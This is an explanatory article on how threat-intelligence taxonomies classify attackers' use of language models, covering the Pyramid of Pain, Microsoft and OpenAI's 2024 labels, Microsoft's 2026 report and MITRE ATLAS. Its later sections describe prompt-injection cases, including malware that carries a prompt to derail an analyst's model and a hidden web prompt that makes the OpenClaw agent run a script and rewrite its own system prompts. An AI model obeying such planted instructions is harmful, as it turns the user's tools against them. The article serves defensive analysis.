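# Taxonomies of how threat actors use language models

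## Why defenders track behaviour as well as indicators

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will help with almost any kind of writing or programming, and some of their users are criminals and spies. Since 2024, the companies that run these models and several security organisations have published catalogues of what such users do with them, including drafting fraudulent emails, debugging malicious code and researching targets. The catalogues use terms from network security, where analysts have long sorted attackers by how they work.

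Defenders also hope these taxonomies will help them recognise attackers who return. An AI provider, a company that runs a language model for others and can see the requests sent to it, can quickly close an abusive account, but the person behind it can open another the same day. If that person keeps working in the same way, the provider might recognise the work even though everything else about the account is new. This hope rests on an older argument about which of an attacker's habits are hard to change.

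### Indicators and TTPs

A threat actor is a person or group that carries out malicious operations, from a lone fraudster to a well-funded team serving a government. Defenders record both indicators and behaviour. An indicator is a concrete trace that a machine can match exactly. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards institute NIST, gives as examples the IP address of a server that controls infected machines, a suspicious domain name, the hash of a malicious file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and the subject line of a malicious email.

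Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) describe behaviour at increasing levels of detail. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the best-known catalogue of them. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, a technique as the "how", and a procedure as the specific way an attacker carries out the technique.

*Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023), a document from the body that writes internet standards, describes a phishing campaign by APT33, a group the security industry believes works for a state. The group's tactic at the start of an intrusion is to gain access to the victim's network. Its technique is spearphishing, or sending malicious emails to a few chosen people. Its procedure is to use documents that imitate legitimate publications, so that a recipient who interacts with one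 sets off the first piece of malicious code. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its industry partners compiled a list of indicators consisting of nine hashes and email subject lines, five IP addresses and seven domain names. A defender with that list can block every item on it, but one who also knows the procedure can watch for the next fake publication, even when it comes from a new domain under a new subject line.

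In practice, usage of "indicator" is looser than this. Paine and colleagues also count a sufficiently distinctive TTP as an indicator. Reserving the term for exact matches, as Johnson and colleagues do, makes the contrast with behaviour easier to follow.

A catalogue of TTPs gives each behaviour a common name. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes how MITRE's catalogue, ATT&CK, came out of exercises on a closely monitored part of MITRE's own network. One team imitated real attackers, another tried to detect them, and both needed the same list of what attackers do. MITRE now fills the list mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports. Analysts use it to describe an intrusion in terms that other organisations can compare with their own, and to look for gaps in their defences. A company that reads how a group steals passwords from a computer's memory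 can check whether its own monitoring would detect this, even if it has none of that group's file hashes.

### The Pyramid of Pain

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report, with long technical appendices, on a hacking group it called APT1 and linked to the Chinese military. The security researcher David Bianco saw that defenders discussed the list of domain names a lot, but said very little about the appendix on how the group's forty-odd tools behaved. In a blog post, *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), he wrote of the appendices that "almost no one is using them effectively".

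Bianco reasons that once defenders can respond quickly to something they have detected, the attacker can no longer use it against them. He ranked six kinds of evidence by how much difficulty that loss causes the attacker, which ranges from none to a great deal.

File hashes are at the bottom. They are extremely accurate, since two different files almost never share one, but an attacker can produce an entirely different hash by adding one meaningless character to the file. IP addresses come next. Someone who connects through Tor or another anonymous proxy may change addresses frequently without noticing. Domain names are slightly harder to change, because the attacker has to register, pay for and host them, and a new one can take a day or two to become visible across the internet. But many providers have lax registration standards, so changing domains is still fairly easy.

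Artefacts are in the middle. They are the distinctive traces that an attacker's activity leaves on a network or a machine, such as an oddly named directory. Bianco's example is a scanning tool that sends websites an identifying string with one misplaced space. If defenders block that string, the attacker has to work out how the tool was detected and then fix it. The fix may be trivial, but this is the first level at which the defender forces the attacker to make any real effort. Tools are the next level up. An attacker whose favourite program no longer evades detection must find or write a substitute and learn to use it well.

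TTPs are at the top. Bianco's example is "pass-the-hash", in which an intruder logs in with the stored, scrambled form of a password instead of the password itself. Several programs can do this, but switching between them does not help an intruder if the defender can spot the act itself in Windows logs. The intruder has to learn a different way of working, which Bianco considered the most time-consuming thing a defender can force an intruder to do. An attacker who always meets such detection must either give up or start again from scratch, and he suspected that giving up would look attractive.

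The pyramid is still in use. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense built a detection method on it in 2023, which *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes. *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026) gives rough times for an attacker to make changes at different levels: under an hour to change a hash, a day or two to rent a new server, and months to redesign an operation.

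The pyramid is still a practitioner's argument about how much effort attackers must spend, and nobody has confirmed it by measurement. Bianco offered examples but no data. Paine and colleagues, who adopt the pyramid, say that researchers have yet to work out how the attacker's pain relates to the durability and precision of a detection. They also give cases that fit the pyramid badly. Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack kit, lets its user reshape network traffic at will, so artefacts that should be awkward to change become easy to change. Hashes also differ in how long they last, since an attacker may replace a decoy document for every campaign but keep the same reconnaissance program for much longer.

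Some evidence fits Bianco's expectation that attackers' methods last. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024), a study of techniques in threat reports, found no significant trend over time for 562 techniques, or 88.3%, and found that 15 techniques made up a third of all mentions. This does not show that techniques last because they are hard to change. The study also tracks attackers as a population, so individual groups could switch techniques while the overall pattern holds steady. The concentration also makes the pyramid less useful for identifying attackers, because if most of them use the same few techniques, a defender who sees one learns little about which attacker is at work.

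Paine and colleagues point out a second drawback of tracking behaviour, which is that precision generally falls as durability rises. A hash match is almost never a false alarm, whereas a pattern of behaviour may turn up in harmless software or in an administrator's ordinary work. Defenders therefore still use indicators alongside behaviour. Indicators are also easy to share and quick to deploy, and attackers do not always change them. In 2021 a British government filtering service that works largely from lists of malicious domains blocked more than 160 million lookups by public bodies.

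### What an AI provider sees

Bianco was writing for people who defend company networks. An AI provider usually cannot see the victim's network, but it can see sign-up details, payments, connections and the text of requests. It can sort these by the same test, according to how hard they are to change.

| Level | What the provider can observe | What the user must do to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | Account, email address, payment card, IP address, API key (the code a program uses to gain access to the model) | Sign up again with fresh details |
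| Middle | Prompts that recur almost word for word, uploaded scripts, the tools connected to the model | Rewrite the prompt, rebuild or replace the tool |
| Top | The kinds of task requested and the order in which they come | Run the operation differently, or do part of it elsewhere |

The indicators in the bottom row are very easy to replace. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell access to its model Claude to AI laboratories trying to copy the model's abilities. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place." Those customers were rival developers, not hackers, but a hacker can replace an account in the same way.

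In a hypothetical case, someone signs up with a free email address, pays with a prepaid card and connects through a VPN, which hides their real IP address. Over ten days, they ask the model to work out which employees of a Dutch logistics firm approve invoices, draft an email to those employees in the name of a haulage supplier, repair a script that copies saved passwords from a web browser, and sort a file of captured logins by how much access each one gives. The provider bans the account one morning, and by evening the user is back with a new email address, a new card and a different VPN server.

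A blocklist of the banned account's details now matches nothing. But the user pastes in the same long opening instruction, which says the work is for a training course and misspells "colleague" in the same place, and then uploads the same script with the same odd variable names. If the provider has kept the instruction and script from the banned account, it can strongly link the two accounts. If the user has rewritten both, the provider can still recognise the sequence of tasks, from staff list to supplier email to password script to sorted logins, now aimed at a firm in Belgium. But it can be much less confident of the link, because a security tester working with the firm's permission might ask for the same four things, and so might a second fraudster who had learned from the same guide.

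The user could also break up the sequence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a series of case reports, describes a Russian-speaking developer of Windows malware who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then moved to a new account. No single account shows the order of the work, so the provider has to link the accounts before it can use the top row of the table. Other users spread their work across companies, so each provider sees only part of the operation. The series' October 2025 report describes a growing number of banned actors who appeared to use several AI models.

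Indicators at the bottom of Bianco's pyramid are still useful. In another case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* series, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. That careless reuse linked activity inside the model to an attack outside it, which a pattern of requests could hardly have done alone. It is also unclear whether changing habits is as hard for language-model users as Bianco supposed, since the model can rewrite a prompt or a script on request.

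### Describing, detecting, attributing

The invented case combines three tasks that a provider can succeed or fail at separately. The easiest is describing the conduct. An analyst who already knows that the banned user was a fraudster can give each step a standard name. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) did this at scale in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, where they matched 13,873 actions to entries in ATT&CK, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned.

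Detection starts with unlabelled requests from all users, and even a good description of a behaviour may be useless for telling which ones come from attackers. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. ATT&CK covers it because intruders run it to find out where they are, but people fixing a faulty connection run it constantly, and an alert each time would swamp the analysts. They suggest recording its use in case it matters later. The request to repair a password-reading script poses a similar problem for an AI provider because it is dual-use, meaning that an attacker or a legitimate user could make it. A company guarding its own network can often resolve the doubt by checking context, such as whether the person running an administration tool works in technical support and is on shift, but an AI provider often has only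 the user's account of what the script is for.

Attribution is the judgement that a piece of activity belongs to a particular actor. A provider may conclude only that two accounts have the same owner, or it may go further and name a criminal gang or an intelligence service. It can ban an account without doing either, but to keep the owner out it must at least recognise the owner's other accounts.

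Strom and colleagues advise against attributing activity from ATT&CK techniques alone, because many groups share them. Deliberate imitation may make such attribution even less reliable. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to act as five known state hacking groups. In the ten runs on a simulated company network, the agents broke in every time, and 55–80% of the techniques they used appeared in ATT&CK's profile of the group they were imitating. The lead authors work for a security vendor, and the agents had those profiles in their instructions. The result shows that such mimicry is feasible but doesn't measure how often real attackers attempt it.

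## The labels Microsoft and OpenAI published in 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had shut down the accounts of five hacking groups linked to the governments of Russia, North Korea, Iran and China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) summarises in one sentence what each group had used the company's models for. Microsoft, whose analysts had supplied the leads, published a longer post the same day that named the types of behaviour. Its appendix lists nine "LLM-themed TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures involving large language models). In a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal (2024), Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, said this was one of the first times, and perhaps the first, that an AI company had publicly discussed how attackers use the technology.

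Microsoft offered the labels as "a common taxonomy" to help many organisations track malicious use of language models and design countermeasures. It was working with MITRE to add them to ATT&CK or its companion catalogue, ATLAS, which mainly covers attacks on AI systems.

Microsoft said it had seen no significant attacks using the models it monitored closely, and no particularly novel techniques. It described early experiments by groups that treated the models as another productivity tool. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4, then its leading model, gave attackers only limited help beyond what public tools without AI already offered, which matched its earlier tests with outside security experts. Later that year, Microsoft researcher Anna Seitz similarly said in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Black Basta and the Use of LLMs by Threat Actors* that the groups were using models for the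 kinds of work they already did.

### The nine labels

The definitions below paraphrase Microsoft's appendix. The examples come from its descriptions of the five groups, and four labels have none.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering useful intelligence on technologies and their possible weaknesses | Forest Blizzard asked about satellite communication protocols |
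| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving scripts that could serve an attack, or getting help with basic scripting | Emerald Sleet wanted a script to pick out certain user events on a computer |
| LLM-aided development | Building tools and programs, including malware | None |
| LLM-supported social engineering | Getting help with translation and messages, probably to win over or manipulate a target | Crimson Sandstorm generated a phishing email that claimed to come from a development agency |
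| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding flaws in software and systems | Emerald Sleet asked about "Follina", a published flaw in a Windows support tool |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Creating or refining payloads, the code that an attack delivers to its victim | None |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Finding ways to make malicious activity blend in with normal activity | Crimson Sandstorm tried to learn how to disable antivirus software through Windows settings |
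| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Finding ways round access controls, such as two-factor login or CAPTCHA tests | None |
| LLM-advised resource development | Developing and modifying tools, and planning operations | None |

The nine labels use eight different participles, from "informed" and "aided" to "directed", but Microsoft does not define them, so an analyst can't tell from a label how much of the work the model did. For example, "LLM-directed security feature bypass" sounds as though the model runs the attack, but its definition covers someone who only asks a model how to get past a login check.

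### Five groups and eleven labels

Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group better known as Fancy Bear, asked about satellites and radar imaging and wanted help with simple scripts for handling files. Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group that had posed as universities and charities to get foreign experts to talk, used the models to find more of them and to draft text suited to phishing emails. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, generated several phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. It also asked for code to support apps and websites.

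Charcoal Typhoon, one of the two Chinese groups, researched companies and security tools, generated scripts, translated messages and asked about commands an intruder would use after breaking in. The other, Salmon Typhoon, has a history of targeting US defence contractors. It translated technical papers, looked for coding errors and asked general questions about intelligence agencies and public figures.

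Microsoft attached between two and four labels to each group.

| Label (without its prefix) | In the appendix? | Forest Blizzard (Russia) | Emerald Sleet (North Korea) | Crimson Sandstorm (Iran) | Charcoal Typhoon (China) | Salmon Typhoon (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripting techniques | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Reconnaissance | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Social engineering | Yes | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
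| Vulnerability research | Yes | | ✓ | | | |
| Anomaly detection evasion | Yes | | | ✓ | | |
| Development | Yes | | | | | |
| Payload crafting | Yes | | | | | |
| Security feature bypass | Yes | | | | | |
| Resource development | Yes | | | | | |
| Refined operational command techniques | No | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Technical translation and explanation | No | | | | | ✓ |

Scripting and reconnaissance account for nine of the seventeen ticks. Every group wanted help with scripts, so that label doesn't distinguish them.

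Microsoft names no group for four of the appendix's labels. It explains that the list also draws on "other potential misuse of AI", so the list mixes conduct that analysts had seen with conduct they expected. The appendix does not distinguish the two. A reader who sees "LLM-optimized payload crafting" there could easily assume that Microsoft had observed a group doing it.

Microsoft applied the label "LLM-refined operational command techniques" to both Chinese groups and "LLM-aided technical translation and explanation" to Salmon Typhoon, but left both labels out of an appendix that it calls a full list. It gives no reason, and the omission may be an editing mistake. Omitting the first label mattered more because it was the only one for what an intruder does inside a network after breaking in. Eight months later, OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024) described an Iranian group, known for attacks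 on water systems, that asked how to extract stored passwords from computers. OpenAI filed those requests under "LLM-assisted post compromise activity", a category missing from Microsoft's list.

### Where the labels overlap

Organisations can share a taxonomy only if they classify the same request the same way, and Microsoft's definitions make that difficult. A script that could be used in an attack counts as scripting, a program written with malicious intent counts as development, and a modified tool counts as resource development. When the fraudster in the earlier example asks a model to repair a script that copies saved passwords, all three labels fit, and the definitions don't include a rule for choosing among them. Microsoft classified Crimson Sandstorm's requests about app and web development as scripting, although it had a label for development.

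Similar requests also got different labels when OpenAI adopted Microsoft's scheme. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) sorts twelve kinds of request from a suspected Chinese group that had also sent phishing emails to OpenAI's staff. It lists help with code for sending text messages under scripting, but debugging code from a larger framework for the same purpose under development. The size of the project may have decided the label, but Microsoft's definitions don't mention size.

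Reconnaissance and vulnerability research also overlap, since both definitions cover learning about possible weaknesses in technology. Microsoft filed Charcoal Typhoon's questions about vulnerabilities under reconnaissance and Emerald Sleet's question about Follina under vulnerability research. OpenAI then filed SweetSpecter's questions about specific CVE numbers, the reference numbers of published flaws, under reconnaissance, although Follina also has a CVE number.

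OpenAI changed how it categorized code obfuscation, which makes code hard for others to read, from one report to the next. In October 2024, it counted the CyberAv3ngers' requests to obfuscate code as detection evasion. In June 2025, it counted code obfuscation by Chinese groups as payload crafting. That October, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), an account of Russian-speaking malware developers, counted it as detection evasion again.

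OpenAI also added labels of its own, and the meaning of one soon changed. In the June 2025 report, "infrastructure profiling" meant pulling IP addresses and host names out of pasted text to build a picture of a network. In October it meant setting up the attackers' own control servers and the tunnels that hide their traffic.

Some of these inconsistencies may have good explanations, since each published row compresses one or more conversations into a line, and OpenAI's analysts could see the rest. Outsiders have only the rows, so if they counted "payload crafting" across OpenAI's reports, they could not tell whether a rise came from a change in what attackers did or in how OpenAI assigned the label. OpenAI's tables also head the column of labels "LLM ATT&CK Framework Category", which could lead readers to think that MITRE maintains the list, although OpenAI says in the text that Microsoft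 had proposed the labels to MITRE.

The labels also differ greatly in breadth. Security feature bypass covers a fairly specific problem, such as defeating a CAPTCHA. Reconnaissance, as Microsoft applied it, covers radar physics, think tanks and the names of intelligence agencies, and resource development includes planning a whole operation. In ATT&CK's terms, reconnaissance is a tactic, while scripting is closer to a technique that can serve many tactics. Microsoft put both in a single flat list, which is one reason the labels overlap, since a person can write a script to do reconnaissance. In its June 2025 report, OpenAI classified most of one malware developer's debugging requests by the kind of work, as development, but classified one by its purpose, as post-compromise activity, because the code announced new victims.

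None of the labels is as specific as a procedure. Microsoft records such details, including the fake development agency and the website on feminism, in its descriptions of the groups. An analyst who keeps only the labels loses the details most likely to help recognise the group again.

### Salmon Typhoon's questions

It is also doubtful that every label describes something a group did. Salmon Typhoon asked about intelligence agencies, notable individuals, domestic concerns, cybersecurity and other hacking groups. Microsoft says these exchanges "mirror the use of a search engine for public domain research", but classifies them as LLM-informed reconnaissance.

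The questions hardly fit the appendix's definition of reconnaissance, which is about intelligence on technologies and their vulnerabilities. Microsoft's description doesn't indicate a victim either. A journalist, a student or a civil servant could ask the same questions for ordinary reasons, and without the group's name, nothing in the description would justify the word "reconnaissance". In this case the label records a subject of conversation and that a known hacking group raised it.

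Tom Burt, then head of customer security at Microsoft, nearly conceded this when he told Reuters that the companies "saw them just using this technology like any other user". Microsoft's new ban on identified hacking groups applied whether or not they had broken the law or the terms of service, according to Insurance Journal. The ban covered Microsoft's AI products but not its search engine, Bing, so Salmon Typhoon could still ask Bing the same questions. Burt defended the stricter rule for AI by calling the technology "new and incredibly powerful".

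Some search-like questions look more like preparation for an attack. The CyberAv3ngers asked which industrial routers are common in Jordan and what the default password is for a particular make of router. OpenAI notes that attackers would once have found such information through a search engine, but asking about a country, a device and a password is much stronger evidence of a planned attack than asking about a public figure. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a network engineer might also ask for the password. Microsoft's scheme gives these questions the same label as questions about public figures.

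There is a reasonable case for keeping the broad label, since spies read public sources before an operation and analysts following Salmon Typhoon would want to know what interests it. The content of such questions can also be useful. Product names in the CyberAv3ngers' prompts showed OpenAI which technologies the group might attack next, including some that earlier public reports had not covered, though the analysts didn't need the label to learn this.

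The scheme also doesn't record whether the model fulfilled a request. Salmon Typhoon asked for code that Microsoft thought might have a malicious purpose, and the model refused. Microsoft reports the refusal under scripting techniques, together with the group's routine requests to fix coding errors. Anyone counting labels would therefore count refused and fulfilled requests equally.

### Finding the accounts

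The analysts started from groups Microsoft already knew, rather than searching all conversations for suspicious behaviour. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them linked to states, by the digital identities and servers they used. It collected activity from infrastructure it had tied to a known group and passed this to OpenAI, which looked for misuse on its own platform. OpenAI then closed the accounts it had identified, and Microsoft classified what the groups had been doing.

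The companies therefore applied the labels at the end of the investigation. They started with indicators near the bottom of Bianco's Pyramid of Pain and worked up to behaviour. Because they already knew that Salmon Typhoon was a hacking group, they could treat its ordinary questions as reconnaissance. The exercise shows that analysts can describe the conduct of known attackers in these terms, but it did not test whether the same descriptions could pick out an unknown attacker among millions of other users.

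The five cases are also limited evidence about misuse in general, because the method could catch only groups that Microsoft already knew, and only when they connected through infrastructure it recognised. Microsoft presents the five as a sample chosen to illustrate the TTPs that the industry needs to track. Neither company would tell Reuters how much activity it had seen or how many accounts it had suspended. The table of ticks therefore does not show how common each behaviour was, even within the five groups.

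CyberScoop's *State-backed hackers are experimenting with OpenAI models* treats the link between queries and known groups as a sign that early efforts to monitor language models were having some success. That is fair, although the success depended heavily on what Microsoft knew from other sources. The article adds that the report probably captured only a slice of the activity, since groups willing to use closely monitored services were probably also trying open models, which are harder to monitor. The finding of no significant attacks has the same limit, which Microsoft acknowledges by referring to the models it monitored closely.

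Several of OpenAI's later cases also started from outside leads. A source told the company that SweetSpecter was sending phishing emails to its employees, and OpenAI found the group's ChatGPT accounts by examining the infrastructure behind that campaign. The Russian-speaking criminals of October 2025 had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. The malware developer who used each account for a single conversation is a partial exception, because OpenAI credits the discovery to its "scaled cyber abuse detection process". This suggests that the company was by then finding some attackers through its own monitoring. OpenAI does not explain how the process works or how often it raises false alarms.

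### Microsoft's report of March 2026

On 6 March 2026, Microsoft published a second report on how attackers use AI, this time arranged by the stages of an attack. It begins with reconnaissance, followed by building infrastructure, deceiving people to gain access, staying unnoticed and developing malware. Seven more headings cover what attackers do after a break-in, from exploring the network to extorting the victim. The 2024 appendix had no label for this activity. The new arrangement fixes several of the older problems.

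| Activity | Under the 2024 labels | In Microsoft's March 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about published flaws | Reconnaissance or vulnerability research | Reconnaissance |
| Writing and debugging malware | Scripting, development or resource development | Malware development |
| Setting up servers and tunnels | No clear place; OpenAI used "infrastructure profiling" | Resource development |
| Working inside a victim's network | "Operational command", missing from the appendix | Seven post-compromise headings |
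| Holding down a job under a false identity | No clear place; OpenAI used "social engineering" for interview answers | Operational persistence and defence evasion |

The new report again includes Emerald Sleet's question about Follina, this time as vulnerability research. That class is now part of reconnaissance, so there is no need to choose between the two. "Resource development" covered tools and planning in 2024, but now mainly covers the web domains and servers that support an attack.

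Arranging the labels by stage still leaves some overlap. Inventing names and email formats for a false identity appears under both reconnaissance and social engineering because it serves both. The evidence is also uneven. The sections on reconnaissance and deception name particular groups, while the seven headings for work after a break-in list kinds of help without linking them to any group. The Follina example was already two years old by then.

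The report also distinguishes between AI as an accelerator and AI as a weapon. Microsoft doesn't formally define either term, but its examples make the first clear. An accelerator speeds up work that people still direct by choosing the objective and target and deciding when to deploy the result. Microsoft found that most malicious use was of this kind, with models producing text, code or media. AI agents that plan and carry out a series of steps, and malware that calls a model while running, are closer to the idea of a weapon. The distinction gives a rough indication of how much the model does, which the 2024 prefixes seemed to give but did not.

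Most of the detail comes from two North Korean operations. One, which Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet, is a scheme in which North Korean IT workers obtain remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They use AI to study job advertisements and write matching résumés, and have used a face-swapping program to put workers' faces into stolen identity documents. Some disguise their accents with voice-changing software during interviews. Once hired, they use language models to write to colleagues and keep up with the work.

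A provider would struggle to notice much of this, because many of the prompts are ones that any jobseeker or employee might type. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026), the Microsoft analyst Greg Schlomer points out that the workers don't need to trick a model into breaking its rules, because models are meant to help with tasks like writing cover letters. He estimates that thousands of people are involved, working in cells that choose their own tools. He thinks this freedom helps explain why they adopted AI earlier than North Korea's more bureaucratic intelligence units.

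Coral Sleet, the other group, spreads malware for money. Microsoft reports that the group used AI coding tools to write and rewrite parts of its malware, some of which carried traces of AI authorship. It also used agents to build fake company websites, set up remote servers, and test and deploy malicious code. Vlad H., another analyst on the podcast, had followed the group for about three years. He said its methods had been fairly consistent until roughly six months earlier, when it started quickly trying new kinds of attack and dropping those that failed. He attributes the change to AI. This is one analyst's impression, without figures, but it conflicts with Bianco's view that attackers find new ways of working especially hard to learn.

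The podcast and the report differ somewhat on how much of the malware writing AI was doing. The report describes the writing of malware from start to finish as still driven by human operators. Asked five days later whether attackers were using malware written entirely by AI, Vlad H. answered "One hundred percent, yeah." Both can be true if a person decides what the program should do and a model writes all of it, so an analyst would need to record separately who directed the work and who wrote the code.

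In March, Microsoft had not yet seen attackers use agents on a large scale, which it attributed to reliability problems and operational risk. In October, its *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) found that North Korean groups were expanding their use of AI, though some were much further along than others. In November, its *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers using an agent framework called ARTEX to search GitHub for exposed application credentials. Agents then used the compromised applications to take further actions inside the victims' organisations.

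## Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI in MITRE's catalogues

Attackers who use ARTEX have a model carry out part of the intrusion. The five groups of 2024 mostly asked a model for help and did the rest themselves. In other attacks, the model belongs to the victim and the attacker tries to make it misbehave. These three kinds of attack leave different evidence with different organisations, though people call them all "AI attacks".

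MITRE's ATLAS catalogue mainly describes attacks on AI systems, while its ATT&CK catalogue describes what intruders do in real networks and has been adding attackers' use of AI since 2024. The division between them was fairly clear at first but has become less so with each release.

### Five roles for a model

A model, or the online service that runs it, can play at least five roles in an attack.

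| Role | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The attacker tries to make someone else's model misbehave | Malware that contains a prompt meant to confuse the AI tool examining it |
| Adviser | The model answers questions or drafts material, and a person decides what to do with it | Kimsuky's search for experts to target |
| Component of malware | A malicious program queries a model while it runs and acts on the answer | LAMEHUG |
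| Communications channel | An AI service carries messages between the attacker and an infected machine | SesameOp |
| Operator | The model chooses steps and carries them out with tools | Intrusions that use ARTEX |

The standard way to attack a model is prompt injection, which means giving it text that it will wrongly treat as an instruction. MITRE's ATLAS lists three types. In direct injection, the attacker types the prompt as a user of the model. In indirect injection, the model picks up the prompt from another source, such as a website or a database, possibly without the user's knowledge. In triggered injection, a user's action or a system event sets off the malicious prompt. MITRE notes in the parent entry that the effects of an injection can last for a whole session.

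One of ATLAS's cases is a malware prototype with a prompt injection embedded in it. PromptRiskDB's *Direct*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS record, lists the case under direct injection, although text that an analysis tool reads inside a file seems closer to MITRE's definition of indirect injection. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a later use of the technique by an active group, which put a prompt injection called GuardBreaker in a malicious script. The injection mentions nuclear weapons, presumably to make the analyst's model refuse to continue.

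Microsoft's 2024 labels mostly describe the adviser role. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) gives two examples of it. Kimsuky, a North Korean group, used language models to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts for its phishing campaigns. APT42, an Iranian group, used them to find official email addresses and research possible business partners. In such cases, the model's output reaches the victim only if a person decides to use it.

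The malware LAMEHUG removes that person from one step. Ukraine's computer emergency response team described it in July 2025 and linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard. The program contains plain-language descriptions of tasks, such as collecting information about the computer. It sends them to a Qwen model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and runs the Windows commands the model returns. A defender who examines the file therefore finds the prompts but not the commands.

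Microsoft's incident responders found the SesameOp backdoor in 2025 while investigating an intrusion. It fetched its commands from OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, and posted the results there. SesameOp hardly used a model, and OpenAI found that the attackers' account had made only limited calls to the service. The case belongs in a catalogue of AI misuse mainly because the attackers relayed their messages through an AI company's servers. This is useful to attackers because a connection to OpenAI looks ordinary on many company networks.

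ARTEX is the clearest current example of a model as operator. It is a framework for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it, including Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet from North Korea and Salt Typhoon from China. They used it to conduct network reconnaissance, attack passwords and other credentials, and exploit web applications. Microsoft says the framework sped up work these groups were already doing. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes the same development more dramatically, as "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". The two accounts are compatible because attackers can carry out old techniques at a new pace, but a catalogue of techniques will not record the change in pace.

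An AI system can also play different roles at different stages of a single attack. In February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page with a hidden prompt for OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts on its user's computer. According to PromptRiskDB, OpenClaw reads the page and silently runs a malicious script, which adds instructions to the agent's future system prompts, the text it receives at the start of each session. The attacker can then send the agent new commands. The agent is first the target and later both the channel and the operator, so an analyst who had to choose one role would leave out most of the attack.

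### What ATLAS covers

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the MITRE centre that helps to develop ATLAS, describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and mitigations "targeting AI-enabled systems". Its structure follows ATT&CK's, and many of its tactics have the same names as ATT&CK's. The ATLAS data file links each of these to its counterpart, but the definitions differ in what is under attack. Initial access means getting into a network in ATT&CK, while in ATLAS it means that the "adversary is trying to gain access to the AI system". That system might be a network, a phone or a sensor platform, and its model might run on the device or in the cloud.

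In September 2025, ATLAS contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The catalogue has almost certainly grown since then. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) reported in May 2026 that its Secure AI project had produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies, though the September figures may already include some of these.

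Some of the case studies describe incidents, and others describe exercises in which researchers showed that an attack was possible, such as HiddenLayer's work on OpenClaw. The number of case studies is therefore a poor measure of how often criminals attack AI systems.

MITRE deals with this problem more directly at the level of techniques. Since September 2025, the data file has graded each technique by the evidence that someone has used it:

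| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Researchers have shown that it works in an academic or research setting |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack) or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system |
| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real incident |

Microsoft's 2024 appendix would have benefited from such a column, since it listed conduct that analysts had seen alongside conduct they only expected. But a grade is ambiguous when its entry covers more than one kind of conduct. PromptRiskDB lists direct prompt injection as realized, and MITRE's definition of that technique covers both an attacker who gains a foothold in somebody else's system and one who misuses a model to produce harmful content, who could be a fraudster arguing with a chatbot. The grade doesn't indicate which has happened in a real incident, and the difference matters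 to a company deciding whether to protect its own chatbot.

Direct injection is thus one of the few places where ATLAS covers attackers' own use of AI. The others include a sub-technique called Generative AI, which covers obtaining a model to help with an operation, and Generate Deepfakes, which covers making synthetic media. Generate Malicious Commands covers programs like LAMEHUG that get their commands from a model, and AI Service API covers using an AI service as a command channel, as in SesameOp.

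These entries are a small minority, and they describe the unusual roles of language models in attacks better than the common one. ATLAS has a specific entry for malware that queries a model, but little more than "obtained generative AI" for a group that asks a chatbot to debug a script or research a company. Recent work on ATLAS has also focused mostly on attacks on AI. For the September 2025 update, MITRE and the security company Zenity developed entries on techniques that target AI agents. The Secure AI project wrote playbooks for rehearsing attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. This is a sensible priority for a catalogue whose readers run AI systems and want to protect them. An AI provider that wants to describe what its malicious customers do has to look mainly in ATT&CK.

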